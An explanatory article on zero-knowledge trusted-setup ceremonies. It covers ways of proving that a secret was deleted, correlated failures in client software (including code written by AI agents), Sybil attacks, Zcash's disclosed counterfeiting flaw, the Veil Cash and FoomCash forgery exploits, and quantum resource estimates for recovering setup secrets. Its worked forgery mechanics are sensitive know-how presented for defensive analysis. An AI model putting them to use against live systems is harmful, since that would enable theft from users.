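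To use this method in a ceremony, an inspector would have to take control of the participant's computer before it generated the secret. They would need to account for every byte of writable memory, including the firmware of the hard drive and other components, and make sure that nothing left the room. Otherwise, the test would show only that the secret was no longer on the computer, and someone could already have copied it elsewhere. The public would then have to trust the inspector. No ceremony seems to have tried this.

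### Signed reports from a chip

Some processors can run a program in an enclave, a protected area that even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read. *SGAxe*, a paper on the failures of Intel's version, SGX, explains that the processor encrypts the enclave's memory and keeps the keys out of reach of all software. The enclave can also send other people a signed report about the program it is running, a procedure called remote attestation. If that program draws a secret, updates the string and erases the secret, Bob has no chance to copy it.

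*Trusted setup with Intel SGX?*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, proposes making an entire reference string this way. The organisers would publish the program so that anyone could audit it. The enclave would run it, and Intel's attestation service would check and certify the enclave's report. Anyone could then verify the certificate and conclude that the program had deleted the secret.

The public would have to trust Intel instead of Bob. The post lists ways in which Intel could cheat, such as helping some users store the secret, approving fake enclaves or manipulating the random numbers. Its suggested remedy is to let anyone offer an enclave and choose among the providers at random.

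An honest manufacturer can also make mistakes. Wang and colleagues note that the security assumptions behind enclaves have failed in real products, and they cite attacks such as Foreshadow, which extracted keys from SGX. Someone with the right keys could sign a report of a deletion that never happened. Someone also has to read the program, because the report identifies it but can't show that it is free of bugs.

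The forum post is only a proposal. Wang and colleagues found more than 40 ceremonies, and all of them used versions of the multi-party protocol instead. But an individual participant could use an enclave for a single contribution, as Zcash's developers suggested before the 2016 ceremony.

### Deletion in quantum form

Nobody can make a perfect copy of an unknown quantum state. *Quantum encryption with certified deletion* (Broadbent and Islam, 2019) uses this to let Bob, who holds an encrypted message from Alice, prove that he has given up any chance of reading it. The paper compares this to returning a locked safe. If Alice gives Bob the safe without the key and he hands it back, he can't read what was inside even if he finds the key later. With ordinary encrypted data, he could return the file and keep a copy.

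In their scheme, Alice sends Bob a series of particles such as photons, each carrying one bit. She can encode a bit in two ways, each with its own matching measurement. The matching measurement gives the bit, while the other gives a random result and destroys the bit. Alice uses one encoding for the bits that hide her message and the other for check bits, and she mixes them in a random order that only she knows.

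To delete the message, Bob measures every particle in the way that reveals the check bits and sends Alice the results. She accepts if the check bits are right. If he had measured them all the other way to learn the message bits, he would have had to guess the check bits. With 128 check bits, his chance of guessing them all would be less than one in 10^38.

Bob could also try something subtler, such as measuring only some of the particles or storing a few for later. The security proof covers these strategies with an uncertainty relation. For n particles, it says roughly that

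(uncertainty about the message measurements) + (uncertainty about the check measurements) ≥ n bits.

If Bob can predict all the check results, the second term is zero, so he can know nothing about the message results. In practice Alice has to tolerate some errors, which might leave Bob with a little information. She therefore hides the message with a hash of the message bits, so that partial knowledge of them is useless.

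*High-Dimensional Quantum Certified Deletion* (Hufnagel, Broadbent and Karimi, 2023) reports the first experiment on quantum certified deletion. In the basic version, 0.96% of the measurements were wrong, well below the 11% the method can tolerate. But the researchers had no practical quantum memory, so the receiver had to choose between reading and deleting as each photon arrived.

In theory, someone with an ordinary computer could store data on a quantum server and later have it deleted, with a certificate that anyone can check, as Kalai and Raizes show in *Semi-Quantum Cryptography with Certified Deletion* (2026). *Constant-Rate Certified Deletion* (2026) shows how to get publicly checkable certificates while keeping the size of the encrypted data proportional to that of the message.

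None of this yet helps a ceremony participant. Broadbent and Islam require Alice to keep the key until Bob has sent his certificate, because someone with both the key and the particles could read the message without disturbing the particles and still produce a valid certificate. In a ceremony, the participant has Bob's role but draws the secret himself, so he can read it from the start and could copy it while it exists as an ordinary number.

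A quantum ceremony would therefore have to create r in quantum form, update the string without revealing r to anyone, and then destroy r. Nobody seems to have designed such a ceremony. It would also require a quantum computer that could do elliptic curve arithmetic with a 255-bit exponent in quantum form. That arithmetic is the main part of the known quantum attack on discrete logarithms, so a computer that could run this ceremony could probably also calculate tau from the published string.

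### What a burnt laptop is worth

Destroying a computer protects an honest participant's secret from later theft. Todd torched his laptop's electronics in case malware had saved his secrets to a chip but failed to send them anywhere. He decided that cutting up the chips was not enough because a skilled attacker might be able to reconnect the pieces. Beekhuizen and Van Epps report that two contributors to Ethereum's ceremony smashed their USB drive with a hammer.

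For everyone else, a film of the destruction is good evidence against carelessness but weak evidence against dishonesty. A careless participant probably wouldn't buy a propane torch and a respirator and drive to a forest clearing, but a dishonest one who already had a copy of the secret might well do so.

The film should persuade a sceptic only to the extent that honest participants are more likely than dishonest ones to make such a film. Suppose a sceptic starts with even odds that a participant is honest, and thinks that 80% of honest participants would make a film but only 40% of dishonest ones would. Seeing the film should raise the odds of honesty to two to one, a probability of about 67%. If dishonest participants were just as likely to make one, seeing it should leave the odds unchanged.

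A dishonest participant might have a strong motive to appear honest. Todd compared Zcash's ceremony to the one that protects the keys of DNSSEC, a security system for internet domain names. He thought that someone who stole those keys would struggle to make money from them, whereas someone with Zcash's secret could create counterfeit coins.

Better recordings can also make the ceremony less safe. Todd pointed out that a video's soundtrack might pick up signals from the computer, which an attacker could analyse years later. He switched off his cameras while typing his random text, so his footage leaves out one of the moments a sceptic would most want to see. He was also reluctant to invite more observers, because they would create new opportunities for an attack and could do little against a skilled magician's sleight of hand.

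Wilcox asked each of the six participants to write a statement about what they had done and seen. A signature on such a statement shows who made it, not whether it is true. But signing commits a named person to a detailed account that others can compare with receipts, recordings and the other participants' statements, so someone with a reputation to lose takes a risk by signing a false one.

The risk is greater because a conspirator who changes sides can easily prove that they kept their secret. If Bob publishes his secret, 7, anyone can raise Alice's 100 to that power and check that the result is the first element of Bob's string, which shows that he never deleted the secret. A conspiracy of six lasts only as long as none of them does this. Still, nobody coming forward is limited evidence of honesty, since all six would have profited from keeping quiet.

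### Relying on a single deletion

Wang and colleagues distinguish between a setup protocol, which is a mathematical procedure with a security proof, and a ceremony, which is the real event where people carry out the protocol and try to earn the public's trust. The security proof assumes that at least one participant is honest, and the ceremony has to make that assumption believable.

The protocol makes this problem much easier because only one participant has to delete their share of the secret. If each of the six participants in the 2016 ceremony had only an even chance of deleting theirs, and their choices were independent, the chance that all six kept copies would be one in 64.

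People can also have different reasons for believing it. Wilcox trusted the other five personally, but recognised that people who didn't know them might want further safeguards. Someone who distrusts everyone connected with the company might still trust Todd, its critic. Bob doesn't need a proof, because he knows whether he wrote 7 on a slip of paper, but he still has to trust his laptop.

Everyone else has to make an assumption they can't check about a person or a machine. With an enclave, they assume that Intel's chips and keys are secure. With a memory test, they assume that the inspector was thorough and honest. With the 2016 ceremony, they assume that at least one of the six participants kept no written copy of their secret and used a laptop that worked as intended.

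## When do many participants count as only one?

The one-in-64 estimate for the 2016 ceremony assumed that the six participants kept or deleted their secrets independently. If one event could make all six fail, the true chance is higher, and inviting more people may not reduce it.

### A floor under the risk

If each participant independently has the same probability p of failing, as in the estimates for Ethereum's ceremony, the chance that all n fail is p^n. With p = 10% and n = 6, that is one in a million.

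Now add a probability c that a single cause, such as a bug in a program they all use, makes everyone fail at once. Engineers call this a common-mode failure. The chance that everyone fails is now

c + (1 − c) × p^n.

With c = 1%, the result for six participants is 1.0001%, about ten thousand times higher than before. Adding more participants would bring it down toward 1%, but never below that.

Two fully independent participants would also both fail 1% of the time, so these six, or a million like them, give only as much protection as two independent participants. If c were 10%, they would give only as much as one. Many participants count as only one when the shared cause is about as likely as a single person failing.

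The formula may even understate the danger of a shared cause. When participants fail separately, their secrets usually end up in different places, so a thief who has Alice's secret still needs Bob's and Carol's. But a backdoor in a program they all use sends all the secrets to whoever planted it.

Splitting the participants among several programs helps a great deal, at least in theory. The table keeps p = 10% and gives each program its own 1% chance of a fatal flaw.

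| Programs | Participants using each | Chance that all six fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 in 8,300 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 in 127,000 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 in 596,000 |

### What participants can have in common

In the 2016 ceremony, all six stations ran the same DVD, so a flaw in it could have compromised them all. Later ceremonies let participants choose their own equipment, but their setups could still have a lot in common.

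A dangerous bug in the client program could be very small. Sigma Prime found a nearly harmless flaw in how Ethereum's software drew secrets, where one number in the code made a function read 32 random bytes instead of 64. If that number had been 4, every secret would have been below 2^32, or about 4.3 billion. The contributions would still have passed every check, but an attacker could have calculated each secret from the participant's published proof within seconds.

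Programs written by different people often use the same libraries. The Ethereum Foundation's final record lists seven command-line programs in five languages, but four of the programs use the same library, blst, for curve arithmetic. The record lists an audit for blst but none for Arkworks, the library behind the main website. SECBIT Labs left the security of such libraries out of its review.

A flawed random number library would be worse. The best-known case happened outside ceremonies, in Debian, a version of Linux. In 2008 its developers disclosed that for about two years their copy of the cryptographic library OpenSSL had started its random number generator from only 32,768 possible values on each type of machine. Anyone could therefore list the keys it might have produced.

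**The browser or operating system.** A web page gets its random numbers from the browser, which normally gets them from the operating system. A malicious update to a popular browser could make these numbers predictable, or copy secrets while the page is using them. An operating system can also save a program's memory, including any secret in it, to disk when the computer hibernates.

Many processors have a built-in random number generator, and a fault in its design would affect every chip of that model. Operating systems usually mix its output with other sources of randomness, which limits the damage. Mixing doesn't help against a processor flaw that lets one program read another's memory.

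A court or an intelligence agency could order every participant in its country to hand over their secrets and say nothing about it. The order would have to arrive before the participants erased their secrets, which leaves little time if a contribution takes a minute. But an agency could approach a browser maker months in advance about modifying its browser, and the modified version would reach users in every country.

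### Do separate programmers make separate mistakes?

The table is based on the assumption that flaws in different programs are independent. Engineers made the same assumption in the 1970s and 1980s, when they proposed having several teams write separate versions of a critical program and choosing each answer by a vote among the versions. Knight and Leveson tested it in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

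Knight and Leveson had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, write a program that reads simulated radar echoes and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more random cases, and counted a failure whenever any of a program's 241 results differed from those of a carefully checked reference version.

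Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. Given their individual failure rates, two or more would have failed together in about 126 of the million cases if their failures had been independent. Two or more actually failed together in 1,255 cases, and in two of those, eight programs failed at once.

Some mistakes were easy for anyone to make. One task was to check whether three points lie on a straight line. If they do, then from any one of them the other two are in either the same direction or opposite directions, and more than one student forgot the second possibility. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives the same answer only if the computer's arithmetic is precise enough. About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs. All the shared faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed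 occurred at both universities, so they can't be due to a common teacher.

Hard inputs can make programs fail together even when their programmers never communicate. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and every program has a 50% chance of getting a hard input wrong but never fails on an easy one. Each program then fails on 0.5% of inputs. If these failures were independent, two programs would fail together on 0.0025% of inputs, but they actually do so on 0.25%, a hundred times as often.

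Writing ceremony software also has hard parts, such as reliably erasing the secret, and separate authors may get the same one wrong.

### The dispute

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading UCLA proponent of the voting method, and several of his former students attacked the experiment for years. They said Knight and Leveson had used classroom programmers, a casual development process, too little testing and a problem too small to allow much variety. In their own experiment, the critics had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults they removed before accepting the programs.

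Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that counting identical faults misses the point, because a vote compares outputs and two different faults can make the same output wrong. They also pointed out that the UCLA specification was 64 pages long and prescribed many of the algorithms, so it left less room for variety than their own.

The reply is one side's account, but it seems right on the main question. According to Knight and Leveson, no published UCLA experiment had tested for statistical independence. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics did test for it, using 20 programs from four universities, and also rejected independence. Nobody had shown whether a stricter development process would make failures overlap less.

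Variety still helped in both experiments, where a vote among three programs failed less than a tenth as often as a single program did on average.

### Newer experiments

Programmers increasingly have AI write their code, so two clients by different people might come from the same model. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. They tried 69 combinations of agent software, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 entry tests. Two or more of these 48 programs failed together in 429 of a million cases, compared with about 115 expected if they failed independently.

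Many of the faulty programs contained the same geometry mistake. They had to find the smallest circle that contains three points, but calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger. Even among faulty programs written in different programming languages, 81 of 146 pairs failed on exactly the same inputs. Voting still cut the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three.

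Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, measured how much groups of programs gain from voting. On 224 programming problems, groups of five got 44% of the improvement they would have got if their failures had been independent. Groups written by a single model got less than 30%. The choice of model mattered much more than the choice of programming language. Translating an existing ceremony client into another language therefore probably adds less independence than writing one from the specification.

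A ceremony can tolerate many more failures than these votes can, because it needs only one good participant. Even in the worst of Knight and Leveson's million cases, 19 of the 27 programs were right. If the failures of ceremony clients overlapped to the same degree, some clients would fail together far more often than if their failures were independent, but at least one would almost certainly be sound. The main danger is a cause that affects every participant, like the 2016 disc.

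It would be hard to show that the chance of such a cause is tiny. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence when software has to be extremely reliable. Ceremonies are even harder to study, since there have been only a few dozen and a leak might leave no trace. Anyone who says a ceremony has a one-in-a-million chance of total failure is therefore relying on an assumption about c.

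### One person with many names

Separate programs don't help if one person runs them all. In 2002 the computer scientist John Douceur described this trick, now known as a Sybil attack, and argued that a network can't realistically prevent it unless a central authority vouches for people's identities.

In a ceremony, a participant with many identities can't undo an honest contribution. Suppose Bob honestly contributes 7, and Mallory then contributes under 50 different names. Her 50 secrets multiply to a single number, x, so contributing x once would have the same effect. To cancel Bob's 7, she would need x = 29, because 7 × 29 = 203, which is 1 modulo 101. But she can't find 29 without knowing 7. Multiplying by zero would also erase Bob's contribution, but the checks reject that. The same is true if some of her turns come before Bob's.

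Majority votes have no such protection. If 100 honest people vote and each account has one vote, Mallory wins with 101 accounts. Bitcoin avoids this by tying influence to computing power, and Ethereum by tying it to coins, so an attacker gains no influence by opening more accounts.

Mallory can still do harm by taking turns that honest people would have used. Suppose nine out of ten participants waiting in a lobby are hers, and each turn goes to one of them at random. The chance that she gets 200 turns in a row is less than one in a billion, so in a long ceremony she would mostly make honest people wait. But she has a 59% chance of getting every turn in a five-turn ceremony. Besides Zcash's ceremony, which had six contributions, Wang and colleagues list one with five, one with six and one with seven. The organisers of a small ceremony can protect it by choosing people whose identities they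 have confirmed, but then the public has to trust the organisers' choice.

Duplicates also inflate the count. If each person has a probability p of failing and 1,000 names belong to three people, the chance that all of them fail is about p^3, not p^1000. For p = 10%, that is one in a thousand. Ethereum's sign-in rules made extra names harder to get but didn't stop people from using them, and the Ethereum Foundation warned others not to treat the contributors as a list of unique people. It added that the duplicates did not weaken the string, since they still contributed randomness.

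An honest person can add protection by contributing twice, once from a laptop and once from a phone, with different software on each. Their contributions then protect the string as long as either device works properly. Contributing ten times from the same browser adds much less protection.

### Making participants more independent

Knight and Leveson observe that hardware engineers look for causes that could disable every copy and change the design to remove them, rather than relying on chance to make designs differ. Ceremony organisers can similarly list the shared causes and look for contributors who would not be affected by any of them. One such contributor is better than several who each avoid a different cause, because two causes can occur in the same ceremony. For example, a browser flaw could expose half the secrets and a library flaw the other half, leaving none hidden.

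Separately written clients are the obvious defence against bugs. Bottinelli recommends them, preferably in different languages, and suggests that even running the same code on a different type of processor adds some assurance. Separate versions also help developers find mistakes. Ethereum's coordinator had two implementations of the curve arithmetic, and Sigma Prime found that they handled some unusual points inconsistently.

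It helps to record which software each participant used. The Ethereum Foundation's *kzg special contributions* (2023) lists the client and curve library used for the special contributions to its ceremony, alongside the story of how they were made. For example, one contributor built a machine in which 23 sensors measured rolling marbles, and used go-kzg-ceremony-client and gnark-crypto to contribute. If someone finds a flaw in either, anyone can look up which of these contributions it might affect.

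Varied hardware means processors of different designs, from different manufacturers. Buying a computer from a randomly chosen shop, as some participants have done, makes it hard for an attacker to tamper with that machine, but it doesn't protect against a flaw in every machine of that model.

To guard against collusion and bribery, Wang and colleagues recommend choosing participants from different parts of the world with different backgrounds and interests, including critics of the project. Critics have something to gain from exposing a plot, and people in several countries are harder to compel with one court order. Participants' names should be public by the end of the ceremony so that outsiders can judge how likely they are to conspire. These measures don't protect against a bug in a program that all the participants use, as Todd pointed out about the 2016 ceremony.

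Reproducible builds, like the one Zcash's developers planned in 2016, let outsiders check that a program matches its published source code. They work only if the developers pin every tool and library to a specific version, and Zcash's developers had not done this for the Rust compiler. In 2022, SECBIT Labs found unpinned library versions in the code for Ethereum's ceremony, and the developers corrected the problem before the ceremony began.

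A reproducible build exposes tampering, but it also gives every user the same bugs. Offering separate clients makes a shared bug less likely, but somebody has to rebuild and inspect each one. A careful ceremony would offer several clients, each with a reproducible build, and find people to check them before the first participant draws a secret.

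## How can a setup fail without any participant cheating?

Even with all these precautions, a ceremony only ensures that people carry out the procedure properly. Zcash's six participants seem to have done that in 2016, but the procedure called for publishing numbers that made forgery possible. Two small projects, Veil Cash and FoomCash, left out the second phase of their setup. A large enough quantum computer could also calculate tau from a published reference string.

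### The mistake in Zcash's first proof system

On 1 March 2018, Ariel Gabizon, then a cryptographer at the company behind Zcash, was at a conference on Curaçao, where he was due to speak the next day about the protocol used in the 2016 ceremony. According to Hackett (2019), in *Zcash Discloses Vulnerability That Could Have Allowed ‘Infinite Counterfeit’ Cryptocurrency*, he was tidying up his presentation when he spotted a small mathematical mistake in BCTV14. This paper, known by its authors' initials and its year, describes the variant of Pinocchio that Zcash had used since its launch.

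The mistake concerned the boundary between the public and private parts of a statement. Suppose the public part, x, is the number of coins leaving the shielded pool. In simplified form, the verifier takes a published element U, calculates U^x, multiplies it by an element P from the proof, and tests the product. P is supposed to depend only on the prover's private numbers. If P could also contain powers of U, a cheating prover with a valid proof for x = 7 could claim x = 50 and replace P with P × U^(−43). The verifier would accept because the product would be unchanged, since U^50 × P × U^(−43) = U^7 × P.

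A consistency check is meant to prevent this by requiring the prover to also supply P^s, where s is one of the setup secrets. Since nobody knows s, the prover can build P only from elements whose s-th powers are in the reference string, and those should be the elements for private numbers. But BCTV14's instructions also required the maker to calculate U^s. Anyone who has U^s can multiply P^s by (U^s)^(−43), and the altered proof passes the check.

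Electric Coin Company's *Zcash Counterfeiting Vulnerability Successfully Remediated* (2019) calls these extra elements "bypass elements". Honest provers never use them, and the file format for Zcash's parameters left them out, so users' computers didn't have them. But the ceremony had followed the paper's instructions, so the public transcript included them. Anyone who had the transcript and understood the mistake could forge proofs, even if all six participants had erased their secrets.

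Experts had missed the mistake for years. BCTV14 had no security proof of its own and relied mainly on the proof for Pinocchio, which it closely resembled. Bryan Parno of Microsoft Research found a different error in the paper in 2015 but not this one. Gabizon and his co-authors also missed it when they tried to write a security proof in their paper on the ceremony. Two later proof systems inherited the flaw.

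At best, a ceremony's security proof shows that the resulting parameters are as safe as those generated by a single honest party. An honest party following BCTV14 would also have computed the bypass elements. A ceremony therefore needs a correct proof system as well as an honest participant, and Zcash's proof system was flawed.

### Four people and a cover story

Gabizon told his colleague Sean Bowe the same night, and Bowe confirmed the flaw. They told the chief executive, Zooko Wilcox, who asked the chief technology officer, Nathan Wilcox, to delete the transcript from public view. As a cover story, the company said it had lost the file by accident. Bowe still had an encrypted backup on a USB stick. He kept the key, and Zooko Wilcox put the stick in a safe deposit box. They later decided to destroy the backup.

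Gabizon proposed an emergency upgrade that would move everyone to new parameters. Bowe suggested hiding the fix in Sapling, an upgrade already due to introduce Groth16 and parameters from a new ceremony. They chose Bowe's plan, and as far as the company knows, nobody outside this group of four learned of the flaw before Sapling took effect on 28 October 2018. Three weeks later, Bowe rebuilt the transcript from the 2016 participants' discs and put it back online.

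On 13 November the company warned two other currencies, Horizen and Komodo, and told them to switch to Groth16 without explaining the flaw. It published the details on 5 February 2019. NIST's *CVE-2019-7167 Detail* rates the flaw 7.5 out of 10, with a high impact on integrity and none on confidentiality, which fits the company's statement that users' privacy was never at risk.

### Did anyone use it?

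Electric Coin Company believes that nobody exploited the flaw. It argues that very few people had the skill to find it and that few had downloaded the transcript. It also searched the blockchain for a trace that an attack might have left and found none. These are good reasons to think exploitation unlikely, but an attack might not have left that trace, and Gabizon showed that one person could find the flaw alone.

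The most direct evidence is the balance of the shielded pool. Payments inside the pool are hidden, but everyone can see how many coins enter and leave it. If more coins had left than entered, some would have to be counterfeit, but withdrawals never exceeded deposits.

However, the balance can reveal only large thefts. Suppose honest users put 100 coins into the pool and take out 60. A counterfeiter could then withdraw up to 40 coins without pushing the balance below zero. The honest owners would discover the loss only when they all tried to withdraw, and perhaps never if some of them had lost their keys. Counterfeit coins still in the pool wouldn't affect the balance. The switch to Groth16 prevented new forgeries but didn't reveal old ones. The company conceded to Hackett that it could not be absolutely certain that no one had counterfeited coins.

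### Was the secrecy justified?

An announcement in March 2018 would have let anyone with a copy of the transcript make money out of nothing before a fix was ready. Attackers would have known from an emergency upgrade alone that there was something to look for. Each additional person who knew of the flaw was also a risk. Neha Narula, who directed a cryptocurrency research project at MIT, told Hackett that someone who knows of a flaw in a cryptocurrency can exploit it easily and anonymously.

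But people were buying and holding a currency worth more than $1 billion in total without knowing that its supply might be unlimited. The company gave them a false explanation for the missing transcript, and until November nobody new could check the 2016 ceremony.

Smaller projects had a stronger complaint. Bitcoin Private, whose coins were worth $18 million, received no warning and was apparently still vulnerable on the day of the announcement. It descended from a project that had split from Zcash to end the payments that helped fund the Zcash company, so the company was deciding whether to warn a rival. Bowe said there was no responsible way to warn Bitcoin Private, and pointed to reports that someone there had secretly created coins for themselves.

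Keeping quiet until October seems justified, because the alternatives would probably have exposed more money. It is less clear whether the company was right not to tell smaller projects after that, since it had already warned Horizen and Komodo without giving them the details. But even a warning like that could have prompted a dishonest recipient to search for the flaw. The security expert Bruce Schneier told Hackett that there is no set procedure for such cases.

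During those eight months, Zcash depended on a much stronger assumption than the ceremony's. The ceremony needed only one of its six participants to be honest. Any one of the four people who knew about the flaw could have forged coins, so all four had to be honest.

### The phase that nobody ran

Veil Cash and FoomCash both used Groth16. Veil Cash was a copy of Tornado Cash on Base, a network linked to Ethereum, and FoomCash was a lottery on both Base and Ethereum. Their developers generated the keys with snarkjs, a popular Groth16 tool, but never made the expected phase-two contribution.

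Write A, B and C for the hidden exponents of a Groth16 proof's three elements. The verifier uses pairings to check that

A × B = alpha × beta + X × gamma + C × delta.

The secrets alpha and beta come from phase one. X is the hidden exponent of an element that the verifier calculates from the public statement. Gamma is used in the public part of the equation and delta in the prover's part, which keeps the two parts separate. Someone who knows private numbers that satisfy the circuit can calculate a suitable A, B and C, and nobody else should be able to.

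zkSecurity's *The First ZK Exploits Happened, and They Weren't What We Expected* explains what snarkjs does. It begins phase two by setting both gamma and delta to 1, as a placeholder. Each contribution then multiplies delta by a secret number and leaves gamma alone. If nobody contributes, gamma and delta stay equal, and the equation simplifies to

A × B = alpha × beta + (X + C) × gamma.

A forger can set C = −X, which makes the last term zero, and then set A = alpha and B = beta. Both sides then equal alpha × beta for any statement.

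In the toy group, suppose alpha is 4, beta is 6, and a false statement gives X = 30. The forger's C is −30, or 71 modulo 101. The left-hand side is 4 × 6 = 24, and the right-hand side is 24 + 30 + 71 = 125, which is also 24 modulo 101. The forger doesn't need to know any of these numbers. They copy g^alpha and g^beta from the public verification key, calculate g^X as the verifier would, and invert it. The forgery would work even if gamma and delta shared a secret value, because the forger never uses it.

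If Dave and Erin had run phase two and made delta 6, as in the earlier example, the forger would need 6 × C = −30. The solution is C = −5, but getting it from g^X would mean dividing a hidden exponent by delta, which requires knowing delta. A single honest contribution would have prevented the forgery.

The flaw was easy to overlook because the verifier accepted all genuine proofs, so a developer who tested the system only with those would have noticed nothing wrong. But the verification keys were on public blockchains, where anyone could see that they contained the same value twice.

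### Who took the money

Around 20 February 2026, someone emptied a Veil Cash pool in a single transaction. The attacker's program made 29 withdrawals of 0.1 ether each, using invented serial numbers and forged proofs. Rekt's *Default Settings* reports that a security-monitoring team then rescued 2.025 ether from the project's other pools, and that the attacker later returned the 2.9 ether, so Veil Cash got everything back. zkSecurity gives the loss as 2.9 ether in its detailed account but 5 in its summary, which is roughly the theft and the rescue combined.

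A few days later, hackers used the same trick to remove more than 99.9% of FoomCash's tokens from its contracts on both networks. zkSecurity describes this as a rescue by white-hat hackers, who break into systems to protect the owners. One of them worked for zkSecurity, so the firm isn't neutral. Since June 2025, FoomCash had offered a reward worth about $500,000 to anyone who could break its system. Rekt, which publishes anonymous authors, calls the event a loss, mentions a dispute over the reward, and doubts FoomCash's account of a white-hat response.

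The two sources also value the tokens differently. zkSecurity gives about $1.5 million in one place and $1.4 million in another, while Rekt gives $2.26 million. The sources most likely used the token's price at different times. Leaving out one of the networks wouldn't explain the gap, because about 81% of the tokens were on Ethereum, and those alone would be worth $1.8 million at Rekt's valuation. The higher figure probably overstates what a thief would have earned, since nobody could have sold nearly all of a small project's tokens at the market price.

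zkSecurity calls these the first known exploits of live zero-knowledge circuits. That depends on how one counts, since Rekt recounts that Tornado Cash's developers used a bug in their own circuit in 2019 to move the funds before anyone else could. In that case, the programmer had written "=" where the circuit language needed "<==", so the circuit didn't enforce one of its equations. No ceremony can repair a circuit that is missing an equation, because an honest setup then protects proofs of the wrong statement.

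After the FoomCash incident, the security company Dedaub searched many Ethereum-compatible blockchains for contracts that stored the same element twice. It found a few Groth16 verifiers with the flaw, but none held much money or had recent activity. zkSecurity also found the flaw in several public code repositories, including a teaching version of Tornado Cash that 248 people had bookmarked. A developer could still copy and deploy one of these.

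Auditors had little chance of catching the problem, because projects often ask them to review the circuit but not the keys deployed on the blockchain. Pashov Audit Group had audited Veil Cash, but the verifier was outside the agreed scope. zkSecurity admits that the same thing could have happened to one of its own clients, and says it will now insist on reviewing deployment. The one-honest-participant assumption is usually about the people who took part in a ceremony, but users of Veil Cash and FoomCash first needed to ask whether anyone had taken part in phase two.

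### Calculating tau from the published string

*Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, published by Google Quantum AI and its co-authors in March 2026, distinguishes attacks by how much time the attacker has. To steal a payment in transit, an attacker must break a key within minutes. To steal from an address whose key is already public, they can take days or longer. In an on-setup attack, the attacker uses a quantum computer to calculate tau, the setup's secret. They have no deadline and need to succeed only once. They can then forge proofs on an ordinary computer for as long as people use the reference string, or sell tau to someone who has never had access to a quantum computer.

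The calculation uses Shor's algorithm, which finds tau from a repeating pattern. In Carol's toy string, where g = 64 and g^tau = 247, the pattern appears in the values of 64^u × 247^v for different u and v. Because tau is 12, lowering u by 12 and raising v by 1 leaves the result unchanged. For example, u = 20 and v = 3 give the same element as u = 8 and v = 4.

A quantum computer can prepare all the pairs (u, v) in superposition and calculate the results for all of them in one run. It can't read out every result, but a further step called a Fourier transform makes the possibilities interfere, so that a measurement gives a random pair (j, k) with k = 12 × j modulo 101. If the pair is (5, 60), dividing 60 by 5 gives tau, which is 12.

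### How large a machine?

Researchers measure the resources an attack needs in logical qubits and Toffoli gates. A logical qubit is an error-corrected unit of quantum memory, made of hundreds of physical qubits according to *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (Babbush and Neven, 2026). Toffoli gates are the operations that largely determine the running time. Google's team estimates that an attack on a 256-bit curve needs either 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, or 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million gates. On a superconducting machine, this would take fewer than 500,000 physical qubits and about 20 minutes. Earlier estimates required nearly 20 times as many physical qubits.

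These figures are for secp256k1, Bitcoin's signature curve. It has no usable pairing, so trusted setups use other curves. The team did not rigorously estimate those, but expects that breaking BN254, which Tornado Cash uses, would take only moderately more resources. BLS12-381, which Zcash's Sapling and Ethereum's ceremony use, has longer coordinates, so parts of the quantum memory would have to be 50% larger. The team still expects the first machines that can break secp256k1 to be able to break BLS12-381 too.

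*Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026) supports this expectation. One version of its design works for any 256-bit prime and needs about 46% more gates than the secp256k1 version, but no more qubits. The qubit count grows roughly in proportion to coordinate length, and the gate count for each point addition grows with the square of that length. A rough extrapolation to BLS12-381 gives 1,750 logical qubits and 230 million gates.

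Schrottenloher published his circuits, but Google's team withheld theirs to avoid helping attackers and published a zero-knowledge proof that they existed. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* describes how a researcher at the security firm forged such a proof two weeks later. The program that counted the gates didn't check for invalid operation codes, and some of these carried out an operation without adding it to the count. The forged proof, which used Groth16, put the circuit's Toffoli gate count at zero. Bugs like these are another way for a verifier to accept a false statement when nobody has the setup secret. Google fixed them, and its estimates stand.

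The estimates kept falling during 2026. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) reports on an open competition in which more than a hundred people and their AI agents improved the most resource-intensive part of the attack, the addition of two curve points. Each entry's score was its number of qubits multiplied by its number of gates. By 26 July the best score was half of Google's, and a later entry lowered it to 42%. Another entry needed only 813 qubits. In October, *Sub-900-Qubit secp256k1 Circuit Within Google's Bound* (Ivezic, 2026) described a circuit with 893 qubits that used no more gates than Google's published limit.

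*How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* (Guang, Xiong and colleagues, 25 November 2026) splits the attack into 102 shorter runs, each of which reveals a little about the secret. The machine has to avoid errors only for the length of one run, so it can be less reliable. However, the total work is almost nine times that of the single-run design the paper started from, even counting that design's expected retries. This would be too slow for someone trying to steal a payment in transit, but not for someone attacking a setup.

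| | Logical qubits | Toffoli gates |
|---|---|---|
| *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies*, fewest qubits | 1,200 | 90 million |
| *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies*, fewest gates | 1,450 | 70 million |
| Schrottenloher, any 256-bit prime, fewest qubits | 1,208 | 106 million |
| Schrottenloher, any 256-bit prime, fewest gates | 1,462 | 84 million |
| Guang and colleagues, each of 102 runs | 1,246 | 11.9 million |

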